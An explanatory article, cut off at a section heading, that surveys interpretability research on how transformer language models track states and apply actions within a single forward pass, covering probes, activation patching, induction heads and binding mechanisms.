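# Whether transformer language models combine a state and an action in a single forward pass

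## States, actions and the single forward pass

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. Much of the text that people give it describes a world that changes: a file gets a new name, a chess piece leaves its square, a cook adds flour to a bowl. To continue such a text correctly, a model needs the world as it stands after the changes, and often no sentence in the text spells that out. Researchers call this ability state tracking, or entity tracking where the text concerns particular things and where they are. A short prompt shows the task:

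> The apple is in Box 1. The key is in Box 2. Anna moves the apple to Box 2. The apple is in Box

The correct continuation is "2". To produce it, a model has to find the sentences about the apple, ignore the key, and let the later sentence override the earlier one. If the prompt ends with "Box 1 is now" instead, the correct continuation is "empty", which does not appear in the text.

The prompt is a small version of the box task, a common test in this field. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) generated worlds of seven boxes with at most three objects in each, followed by twelve random operations that put an object into a box, take one out or move one to another box. They asked about every box before the first operation and after each one, for 91 questions per world. They chose boxes because a book is as likely to be in one box as in another, so a model can't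 guess the right box from the wording. They also left out any operation that empties a whole box, since a model that read such a sentence could ignore everything before it.

Models can do at least some of this, but researchers disagree about how. In particular, they disagree about whether a model combines the state and the action in a single forward pass, before it writes any intermediate text.

### The transition function

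A *state* is what is true of the described world at a given moment, such as which box holds the apple. An *action* is a described event that changes the state. The rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action is the *transition function*:

s' = f(s, a)

Automata theory offers a formal way to describe states and actions. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, work with semiautomata, which consist of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of inputs Σ and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and an input, so that q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). Later states depend only on the current state and the inputs still to come, not on how the current state was reached. A deterministic finite automaton adds a starting state q₀ and a set F of terminal states. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for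 State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, treat box prompts as deterministic finite automata. They also test models on automata without the boxes, where a prompt lists two transitions (action M leads from state a to state b, and K leads from b back to a), then repeats M and ends where the next state belongs.

The simplest example of Liu and colleagues has a single bit for its state and two inputs, "toggle the bit" and "do nothing". A file with a lock behaves the same way. With one more action, "lock", its whole transition function fits in a small table:

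| Current state | do nothing | lock | toggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | locked | open |
| open | open | locked | locked |

The columns differ in what a model needs to know to give the answer. Under "do nothing" the answer is the old state, which a model can copy. Under "lock" both entries are the same, so the action alone determines the answer. Only "toggle" requires both the old state and the action, because knowing only that the file was locked, or only that it was toggled, is not enough to tell whether it is open now.

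### The parts of a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of the model that matter here. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then keeps one running vector at every token position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer in a stack reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

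Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another. For position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a weight, multiplies the vector at each j by that weight and by a learned matrix, and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream at i. The weights depend on a comparison between the vector at i and the vector at each j, so a head can give more weight to particular content, such as an earlier mention of the same box. The second part is a feedforward network, which applies a non-linear function at each position separately. A state in one sentence and an action in another therefore can't be combined until an attention head brings information about them to the same position.

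Position i can attend only to positions up to and including i because, in training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and a position that could attend to later ones would have the answer in its input. When someone prompts the trained model, only the prediction at the last position is used. The model multiplies the top-layer vector there by one more matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Information in the prompt can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the last position by the top layer.

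### What counts as one pass

A *single forward pass* is one run of the network over the whole prompt, ending in the prediction of one next token. The model processes all prompt positions together, first through layer 1, then through layer 2, and so on to the top. A longer prompt adds positions but no layers, so the number of steps that can follow one another stays the same: GPT-3 has 96 layers whether the prompt describes one action or fifty. (A looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token, gets more steps out of one pass.)

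The definition excludes text that the model writes and then reads back. In *chain of thought*, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and each token it writes requires another pass. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats those tokens as the state of the computation, since each pass can do only a bounded amount of work and the next pass receives only the token sequence. Once a model has written "the apple is now in Box 2", it can read the apple's location from the text instead of tracking it.

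Filler and pause tokens are extra tokens with fixed content that a developer adds to the prompt to give the model more room to compute. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) counts them as part of the single pass because the model did not produce their content. It also includes models that have learned in training to do without a written chain, since they too answer in one pass. A short answer can still take several passes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) caps answers at 32 tokens on some benchmarks and calls this the "single-pass condition" as shorthand, while noting that m output tokens always take m passes. Similarly, if the answer lists three objects in a box, the first object comes from the first pass, but by the third the model has already read two of its own answers. Experiments on the network's internals therefore tend to examine the pass that produces the first word of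 the answer.

### Where state and action can meet

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a box prompt into a description of the starting state, then the operations, then the query. Because information flows only forward through the text, this order leaves two main places where the model could combine a state and an action.

One place where the model could combine the state and the action is at the action's own tokens. When it processes "Anna moves the apple to Box 2", the positions in that sentence can attend to the earlier sentence that put the apple in Box 1. A layer could combine the two there and store the result for later use. But nothing computed at those positions can depend on the question, which comes afterwards. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) states the general constraint that, wherever the input is cut, what the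 model has computed about the part before the cut is independent of the part after it. An update at the action's tokens therefore has to be useful for any question that might follow, whether about the apple, Box 1 or Box 2. This would change if the question came at the start of the prompt, because every later position could then attend to it.

The other place where the model can combine the state and the action is the last token of the prompt, once the question is known. From there, attention can retrieve just the information relevant to the apple. The model then has much less to keep track of, but it has to do all the combining at one position, in the layers that remain after it has processed the question. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a new state that depends freely on the previous one has to be in a higher layer than the previous one. This matters little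 for one action, but with a long series it matters a good deal whether the model works through the actions in order or handles them all at once. Tang and colleagues test those two possibilities separately.

### Joint use and its substitutes

*Joint use* means that the action's effect on the answer depends on the state. A correct answer does not prove joint use, because simpler methods often produce the same word.

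The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without combining the state and the action is to copy from the prompt. In the opening prompt, "2" is the last box mentioned, so a model that repeats the last box named alongside the apple answers correctly without registering where the apple was before. A model can also copy the initial state and ignore the action. When no operation affects the box in question, the initial description already contains the answer, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports these cases separately. Kim and Schuster found that one family of models, Flan-T5, did roughly this. It scored high on boxes whose contents were the same as at the start and low on boxes whose contents had changed, because it mostly repeated the initial description.

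In another substitute, which is harder to spot, the state and the action affect the answer independently, and the sum of their effects can still produce the right answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a mechanism of this type in how models recall facts. When Pythia-2.8b is prompted for the country of the Colosseum, some heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, including Rome and Italy. Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries. Italy gets both increases and ends up with the highest score. The heads that respond to the subject do so whatever the question is. Given a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

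The same trick would solve part of the box task. If a box holds a clock and a jar, and someone removes the jar, the description raises the scores of "clock" and "jar", and the removal lowers the score of "jar". "Clock" then has the highest score, even though the model hasn't computed what the box now contains.

The toggle does not yield to it, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let D be the logit of "open" minus the logit of "locked", so that the model answers "open" when D is positive. If state and action contribute separately, then D = g(s) + h(a) for some functions g and h. Correct answers in all four cases require:

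- g(locked) + h(toggle) > 0
- g(open) + h(do nothing) > 0
- g(open) + h(toggle) < 0
- g(locked) + h(do nothing) < 0

The sum of the first two lines is positive and the sum of the last two is negative, but both sums consist of the same four terms, so no choice of g and h satisfies all four lines. Elhage and colleagues found a related problem in models with a single layer of attention and no feedforward network. If one head in such a model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

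Real language models have many layers and non-linear parts, so they can in principle escape the limit. In an experiment, only some actions require the model to combine the action with the state. Toggles and swaps do. For example, "swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" sends the apple to Box 2 only if it was in Box 1. If the action instead moves the apple to a named box and the question asks where the apple is, the model can answer correctly just by copying the box's name.

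### Probes and patches

Researchers mostly use two tools to study what happens inside the pass. One is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the file is locked, and then tested on prompts it has not seen. If the probe does well, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) notes when it introduces the method.

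Probes can also score well on cases that don't require combining a state and an action. Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Li et al., in which probes decoded the contents of beakers of coloured liquid after a series of pourings and drainings. The probes were right about 75–76% of the beakers. But 62.7% of the beakers were unchanged from the start, and another 24.9% had ended up empty, which can often be predicted from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" alone. On the remaining 12.4%, where state and action both mattered, accuracy was 3.1%.

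*Activation patching* tests use rather than presence. It starts from a *counterfactual pair*, two prompts that differ only in a chosen detail and so have different correct answers:

- Clean: "The file is locked. Sam toggles the lock. The file is now", with the answer "open".
- Corrupted: "The file is open. Sam toggles the lock. The file is now", with the answer "locked".

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment, which uses two prompts and three forward passes. The first pass runs the clean prompt and saves the internal activations. The second runs the corrupted prompt unchanged, as a baseline. The third runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation, such as the residual stream at the word "toggles" after layer 10, with its saved value from the first pass. If the answer shifts from "locked" towards "open", that activation carried information about the file's original state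 that the rest of the network used. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position to map where the network carries the difference between the prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of patching matters, because the two directions can identify different components. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the right answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to keep it.

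The usual measure is the *logit difference*, LD: the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one. Li, Guo and Andreas normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

NLD = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then NLD = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because components of the network add to logits directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model improves the logit difference too, by lowering the wrong answer's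 logit, so both scores are worth checking.

With the file prompts, the start and end of the patching map are known in advance. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at "locked" and "open", so only a patch there can change the output. After the last layer, only a patch at the final position can. Between those layers, if the effect passes through the words "toggles the lock", the state has reached the action's own tokens. If it goes straight from the first sentence to the final position, the state and the action can only have met at that position. A second pair of prompts, which keeps the file locked and differs only in "toggles" and "checks", traces the action in the same way. Neither map alone shows that the model combined the state and the action, since information can reach a position without being used there.

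Experiments with these tools have led to three rival views. Li, Raman and colleagues favour the view that, on their bare automata, models match patterns seen earlier in the prompt and do not combine state and action at all. Tang and colleagues hold that models leave the facts where they appear in the text and, once the question comes, gather the relevant ones in parallel at the last token. Li, Guo and Andreas, who trained models on long sequences of rearrangements, find that the models compose the actions with one another, layer by layer, until they produce the final state.

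## The view that models match patterns and do not combine state and action

A language model can get many state-tracking prompts right by finding an earlier stretch of text that resembles the current one and repeating what came after it. If action M led to state b earlier in the text, the model can predict b after the next M without any transition function. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (May 2025), Li and colleagues think their models most likely do only this on bare automata.

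### Three tasks for small models

Their box task is similar to Kim and Schuster's but simpler. In their printed example, the hat and the ball start in Box A and the glove starts in Box B. The hat and the ball then move to Box B, and the prompt ends by asking where the glove is. The answer is Box B, but the glove never moves, and Box B is also the last box mentioned in the moves, so a model could easily answer correctly without tracking the moves.

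In the automaton task, lowercase letters stand for states and uppercase letters for actions. The model reads a random series of transitions and predicts the state after the last action. The fruit task is closer to a logic puzzle. Kate, Sarah, Jack and Dean visit a shop with four different fruits, and each gets one. Sarah gives Jack the peach, so she can have any of the other three.

Li and colleagues gave these tasks to three families of models: TinyStories (8 to 33 million parameters), GPT-2 (117 million to 1.5 billion) and Pythia (mainly 14 million to 1 billion). On the box task, larger GPT-2 models did better, and accuracy fell as the number of boxes and moves increased. The fruit task was much harder for every model. On the automaton task, the largest TinyStories model did worst of all, although it has more than twice as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model. As the number of states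 grew, GPT-2's accuracy declined smoothly, while Pythia's dropped sharply.

Surprisingly, models generally did better on the automaton when the text contained more transitions. They tended to reach perfect accuracy with few states and many transitions, while models of every size struggled with many states and few transitions. A longer history would help a model that copies, since it would have more to copy from, but it would also help an ideal reasoner. A model that already knew the automaton's rules could apply them to the current state and would gain nothing from a longer history. The prompt never states those rules, so even an ideal reasoner has to see where an action leads from a given state before it can predict that transition.

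### How copying gives the right answer

The best-known copying mechanism in transformers is the *induction head*. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. In the first layer, the position that holds B attends to the previous token, A, and adds a record of it to its own vector. In the second layer, the position that holds the new A finds this record and copies B from the same vector. Without the first layer, B's vector would contain no record of A for the new A to match.

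Models as small as those of Li and colleagues have such heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored eight small open models on how well their best head follows this pattern. Pythia-70M scored 0.869 and Pythia-160M scored 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. Switching off the best head in Pythia-70M damaged the model's copying, but switching off the feedforward block in the same layer damaged it more.

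In the sample automaton prompt from Li and colleagues, M leads from a to b, K leads back to a, and the text ends "Take action M, go to state". The answer is b. An attention head can find the earlier "M, go to state" and copy the b that followed it. The head does not use the current state, a, and would have produced b from any other state. The match must include M, because the word "state" alone has already been followed by a, then b, then a again.

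Transformers can learn to match on several recent tokens instead of one. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from random automata, with a new automaton in each problem. The models developed heads that do this matching, which the researchers call n-gram heads. A simple model that counts what followed the same few tokens earlier in the prompt nearly reproduced the transformers' predictions. Building n-gram heads into other networks also improved their predictions of ordinary text, so this kind of copying is useful beyond automata.

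Now suppose that M leads to different places from two states. Without the filler words, the sample prompt is "a M b K a M". A changed version could be:

> a M b M c K a M

Here M leads from a to b and from b to c. The current state is a, so the answer is b. But M has come before both b and c, and c more recently, so an attention head that matches on the action alone either splits its prediction between them or wrongly predicts c.

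A head that matches on two tokens still succeeds, because it finds "a M" at the start and copies b. This is joint use because the answer depends on the state and the action together, even though the model has only looked up an example. So this view requires models to copy in a way that ignores the state.

### The two patching tests

Li and colleagues patched from clean to corrupted runs in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-1B and the largest TinyStories model, and measured how much of the clean answer's logit this restored. They averaged over 100 clean and corrupted pairs, with sequences of 1 to 10 or 20 to 100 transitions.

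They call the first test "different states, same action". Action A leads from a to b but from c to d, and the corrupted prompt replaces the c with an a, so the record contradicts itself. In the second test, they change the starting state and then add a long run of actions that don't change the state. The table gives their example sequences and what a copying head would find in each.

| | Different states, same action | Irrelevant actions |
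|---|---|---|
| Clean sequence | a A b B c A d B a A | a A b B a C a C a A |
| Corrupted sequence | a A b B a A d B a A | b A a B b C a C a C a A |
| Earlier states after "A", clean | b, d | b |
| Earlier states after "A", corrupted | b, d | a |
| Earlier states after "a A", clean | b | b |
| Earlier states after "a A", corrupted | b, d | none |

In the first test, information about the changed state did not reliably reach the last token. Information about the action did not reach it either, but both prompts contain the same actions, which limits what the patch could show about them. Li and colleagues conclude that "joint state-action reasoning is not preserved". In the second test, state information traveled past the irrelevant actions to the last token, often at layer 24 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 in Pythia-1B.

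The table suggests that heads matching only on "A" would explain both results. In the first test, such a head finds b and d in both versions, so the change from c to a makes no difference. In the second test, it finds b in one version and a in the other, and that difference would show up at the last token. A head that matched on "a A" would have responded to the change in the first test as well. This is the best evidence for the strong form of the view, since it counts against even the two-token lookup. However, it depends on the printed examples being typical, and the second example can only be a sketch, because its corrupted sequence is one step longer than the clean one. Li and colleagues also show the effects as heat maps and give no threshold for what counts as "reliably".

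Both tests identified the same heads, notably head 20 in layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues classify it as a "next-token head" based on its attention pattern, and they found another in Pythia-1B. They don't define the term, but it would fit a head that copies what came next. They attribute the apparent state tracking to a weak interaction between several such heads.

The box results look like copying too. Li and colleagues patched GPT-2 XL on another 100 pairs, each with three boxes, three objects and two moves. The five heads with the largest effect attended from the last token to the destination in the relevant move, such as the "A" in "Move the watch into Box A".

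### A dispute over copying in a larger model

There is a similar argument about Llama-3.1-8B, which is several times the size of GPT-2 XL. In 2025, Park and colleagues arranged sixteen words in a four-by-four grid and gave the model a random walk between neighbouring words. After about a thousand words, the model put roughly 90% of its probability on words next to the current one, and its internal vectors for the words had taken on the shape of the grid. Park and colleagues inferred that the model had learned the grid and was using it to choose the next word.

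*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account, in which the model copies a word that followed the current word earlier. Any word that followed "apple" before must be a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a legal step. Switching off the four strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and switching off the top 32 cut it to 0.40. Switching off random heads instead left it near 0.85. The grid shape may also be a by-product. When Arditi took sixteen random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, the grid appeared after one round of averaging.

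Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both shapes in the model's vectors at once, in separate directions. They also patched the activation at the last position from a grid run into a ring run. In the late layers, the patch raised the scores of grid neighbours, even for steps the ring prompt had never shown. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the whole graph in parallel. The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the patched activation came from a run in which the model had read a long walk on the grid and could have copied those steps before the patch.

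A cleaner test uses moves that never appear in the text. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models a random walk and some examples of a rule such as "two steps down", then asked them to apply the rule to a new word. Words two steps apart are never adjacent in the walk, so copying pairs from it doesn't help. The models encoded the layout but had trouble using it. By contrast, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that worked examples can get models to use the layout in a similar task with two steps to the right.

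### Vafa's tests of implicit world models

Researchers can also test for a state without examining the model's internals. If a model predicts from the current state, it should allow the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state, and different continuations after histories that end in different states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns these requirements into scores for *compression* and *distinction*. The scores are meant to be stricter than counting legal next moves, a test that a model can sometimes pass while knowing nothing about the board. In a version of Connect-4 with a thousand rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

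A transformer trained on turn-by-turn directions for the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan gave legal next turns nearly 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection from its vectors in 91% of cases. But its compression score was only 0.10, and its distinction recall, the share of distinguishing continuations it recognised, was 0.20. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

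A model trained on random walks through the same streets did far better. Its distinction recall was 1.00, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half the turns were detours. Its compression score was only 0.50, but this measure is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The model's predictions clearly depended on its current location, although the earlier route also affected them. The results therefore depend heavily on the training data. Large language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression.

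The follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, includes a task very close to the transition function. An agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. Transformers trained on such sequences always predicted legal moves. The experimenters then retrained them briefly on arbitrary labels for the positions, to test whether they would give the same label to different sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.483, against 0.782 for an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a state forward from step to step. Predicting the next legal move seldom requires the exact state, and the models tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal there, as they are at the three inner positions of a five-position line.

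In the same work, a transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but, when retrained to predict forces, produced a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the training set-up. Their transformer learned Newtonian forces when they gave it continuous coordinates, added noise to its training inputs and let it attend only to the immediate past. When it could attend to a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued the curve instead of learning the rule for the next state.

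### Newer models

Li and colleagues patched small, old models. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019, and Pythia-1B and TinyStories date from 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated their two tests on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the finding that state and action stay separate is based only on these older models.

Behaviour has changed with scale. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states, especially with chain of thought, while the previous generation often failed after a certain number of steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) reported that frontier Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on "aperiodic" tasks, where repeating an action eventually stops changing anything, as with "lock". On harder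 classes, which include toggles, they got much worse as sequences got longer. Copying would stop being enough at roughly that point, but accuracy alone can't show whether reliance on copying caused the decline.

The closest study to a replication is *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which patched Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B while they acted as agents among files whose locks change. Much of the effect of the episode's history on the model's chosen command passed through the middle layers, even though later mentions of the file never indicated whether it was locked. Tang and colleagues likewise found that, on box prompts with several operations, larger models move the relevant information to the last token. Li and colleagues could not reliably find this movement in their first test.

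## The view that models collect the relevant facts when the question comes

A model that has read "The apple is in Box 1. The key is in Box 2" has to represent which object is in which box. Researchers call this *binding*. A model needs binding before it can handle any action, because without it the model has no state for the action to change.

Research on binding led to the view that a model labels facts as it reads them, then uses the labels to fetch the relevant ones when the question comes.

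### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same label, which they call a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair, so Alice and France share one label and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches his.

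In their account the label is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word. For a person e and a country a in pair number k, the model stores

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f represents the word and b represents the pair it belongs to. If this is right, an experimenter can change the label and leave the word alone. The difference b_A(1) − b_A(0) is roughly the average vector of the second country minus the average vector of the first, taken over many passages. Adding that difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should exchange their labels, so that the model now places Alice in Bangkok.

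In LLaMA-30B, swapping the countries' labels cut accuracy on the original answers from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03, and swapping the people's labels had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 0.97, because the two changes cancel out. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

The labels also carried over between tasks. With three pairs per passage, accuracy on the capitals task was 0.88 with labels estimated from its own passages, 0.80 with labels from a task about fruits, and 0.31 with random labels. The interventions worked better in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are not the only way models link things.

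### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Binding IDs explain how a model marks which items belong together, but not how it uses those marks to answer a question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a shortened version of one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

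The model first gives each character, object and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second among its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. By about layers 33 to 38, the vector at the word "coffee" contains copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup, which form the *address*. The same vector also contains the *payload*, the information to retrieve, which here is the coffee's own ID, "second drink".

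When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token, where they form a *pointer*. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens, finds the match at "coffee" and brings that token's payload, "second drink", to the last token. Between layers 52 and 56, the model repeats the operation with "second drink" as the pointer and the word "coffee" as the payload. Prakash and colleagues call each operation a *lookback*.

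Their best evidence is a patch that produces an answer that is wrong for both prompts. They paired the original story with another in which the characters and objects come in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so that the correct answer is "tea" and the tea comes first. They then copied the vector at the last token from the new story into the original. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already contained the word itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently made it answer "beer", because at that depth the vector meant only "first drink", which in the original story is beer. If the vector had contained the word "tea" or "coffee", the patch could not have produced "beer".

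A lookback resembles an induction head, but an induction head passes a record of a token only to the position right after it. In a lookback, the model copies the same ID to both the token that holds the answer and the token where it will need that answer. Many questions can match the same address, which helps because the model stores the facts before it reads the question.

The stories also include a simple kind of update. If a later sentence states that Carla can see what Bob does, the correct answer to a question about Carla's beliefs can change from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues found that the model handled this with another lookback, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom, and that the model probably retrieves the observed character's ID this way.

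### Several mechanisms at once

Most of this research used two or three pairs. Order is an unreliable label in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of twenty groups, in the style of "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", and found three signals that work together. When the question is "What does Joe love?", the *positional* signal records which clause holds the answer, the *lexical* signal records the word "Joe", which leads the model to the clause containing it, and the *reflexive* signal points directly at the answer, "jam". Models need the reflexive signal for questions such as "Who loves jam?", because "Joe" comes before "jam" in the list and information can't flow backwards from "jam" to "Joe".

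The positional signal dominated at the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's choices, and it often led to a neighbouring clause. A simple formula that mixes all three signals matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing evenly among the clauses.

The mixture also depends on the architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared 22 open models. Thirteen of them, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, encode token positions the same way in every layer, and all thirteen relied most on the positional signal. The other nine, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary the encoding between layers, and each relied most on either the lexical or the reflexive signal. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in Gemma-4-2B. Findings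 about order labels in older models may therefore not hold in detail for newer ones, although all 22 models retrieve facts by some mixture of the same three signals.

Binding also has a limited capacity. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of names paired with tasks and measured how many pairs it took for a model's recall to drop halfway to chance. The median was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. A weak model could therefore fail the seven-box task because it can't keep seven boxes apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that recall of fixed pairs doesn't show whether a model can update them.

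### The box task with actions

Tang and colleagues took up that question with a version of the box task of Kim and Schuster. A prompt cut down to three boxes would look like this:

> The cup is in Box 0, the pen is in Box 1, the ring and the map are in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the ring from Box 2. Move the cup in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The next word should be "pen", "watch" or "cup". The example contains one operation of each type (PUT, REMOVE and MOVE). Kim and Schuster's descriptions had the form "Box 1 contains the pen". Tang and colleagues reversed this to "the pen is in Box 1", so that the query no longer repeats the start of the description and a model can't answer by simple induction.

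They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, mostly without worked examples in the prompt. Their main results come from CodeLlama-13B, which does poorly on the full task. When one operation affected the queried box and the box wasn't empty, it listed exactly the right contents only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% with empty boxes included, and 91.3% when the prompt contained two worked examples. But CodeLlama-13B got the first object right in 91% of prompts with a single PUT and 84% with a single REMOVE. The experiments on its internals mostly use prompts where it got the first object right.

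Tang and colleagues set out four hypotheses, two about what happens as the model reads and two about what happens at the last token:

- H1: The model updates the contents of every box as it reads, so that a single vector at the end represents the whole world.
- H2: The model gathers only the facts about the queried box, after the query has named it.
- H3: At the last token, the model applies the operations on that box in order, one after another through the layers.
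- H4: At the last token, the model handles those operations in parallel.

### What the probes found

To compare H1 with H2, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the", with one probe per set for each of the 100 objects in the dataset. A *global* probe predicted which box held its object, or that the object was absent. A *local* probe predicted only whether its object was in the queried box.

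Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given prompt, and "absent" is an easy answer for those, so Tang and colleagues also scored the probes on only the objects that the prompt mentioned. On these non-trivial cases, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Other probes could identify which objects the prompt had mentioned, so the vector contained some information about the rest of the world, but not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B gave a similar result.

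This is good evidence that the last vector does not contain a complete picture of the world. But the 0.9 accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because if a prompt mentions ten objects and two of them are in the queried box, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 80% of the time. Recall (the share of objects in the box that the probe finds) and precision (the share of its "yes" outputs that are right) are more informative.

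Tang and colleagues report both measures in a test of a weaker form of H1. A model might spread the world over many tokens, for example by storing the updated contents of Box 1 at the latest mention of Box 1. They looked for this at the box number in each operation. The results for CodeLlama-13B were:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
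| Box number in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy at the operations is nearly as high as at the end, but the probe there misses most of the contents, and its "yes" predictions are usually wrong. The probe at the final "the" does much better, though far from perfectly. The model seems to collect the contents of the queried box only after the query. This evidence is incomplete because the probes at the box numbers read only the last layer. Tang and colleagues chose that layer because the local probes at "the" did best in the final layers, but a model could hold an updated state at an operation's tokens in the middle layers and no longer keep it in the last one.

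To test H3 and H4, they trained probes at the last token to read earlier states of the queried box. Suppose Box 1 starts with a pen, gains a watch and then gains a cup. If the model applied the operations in order, "pen" alone should be easiest to read in a lower layer, "pen and watch" higher up, and all three higher still. But the probes for earlier states showed no consistent peak in earlier layers. They worked in about the same layers as the probes for the final state, only less well. H4 predicts this, because states a few operations apart share many objects. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B.

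Li, Guo and Andreas, by contrast, found that models trained on rearrangements did combine them through the layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the text. Each box operation names its object, so a model can find the answer in the prompt without working out the states in between.

### How PUT works

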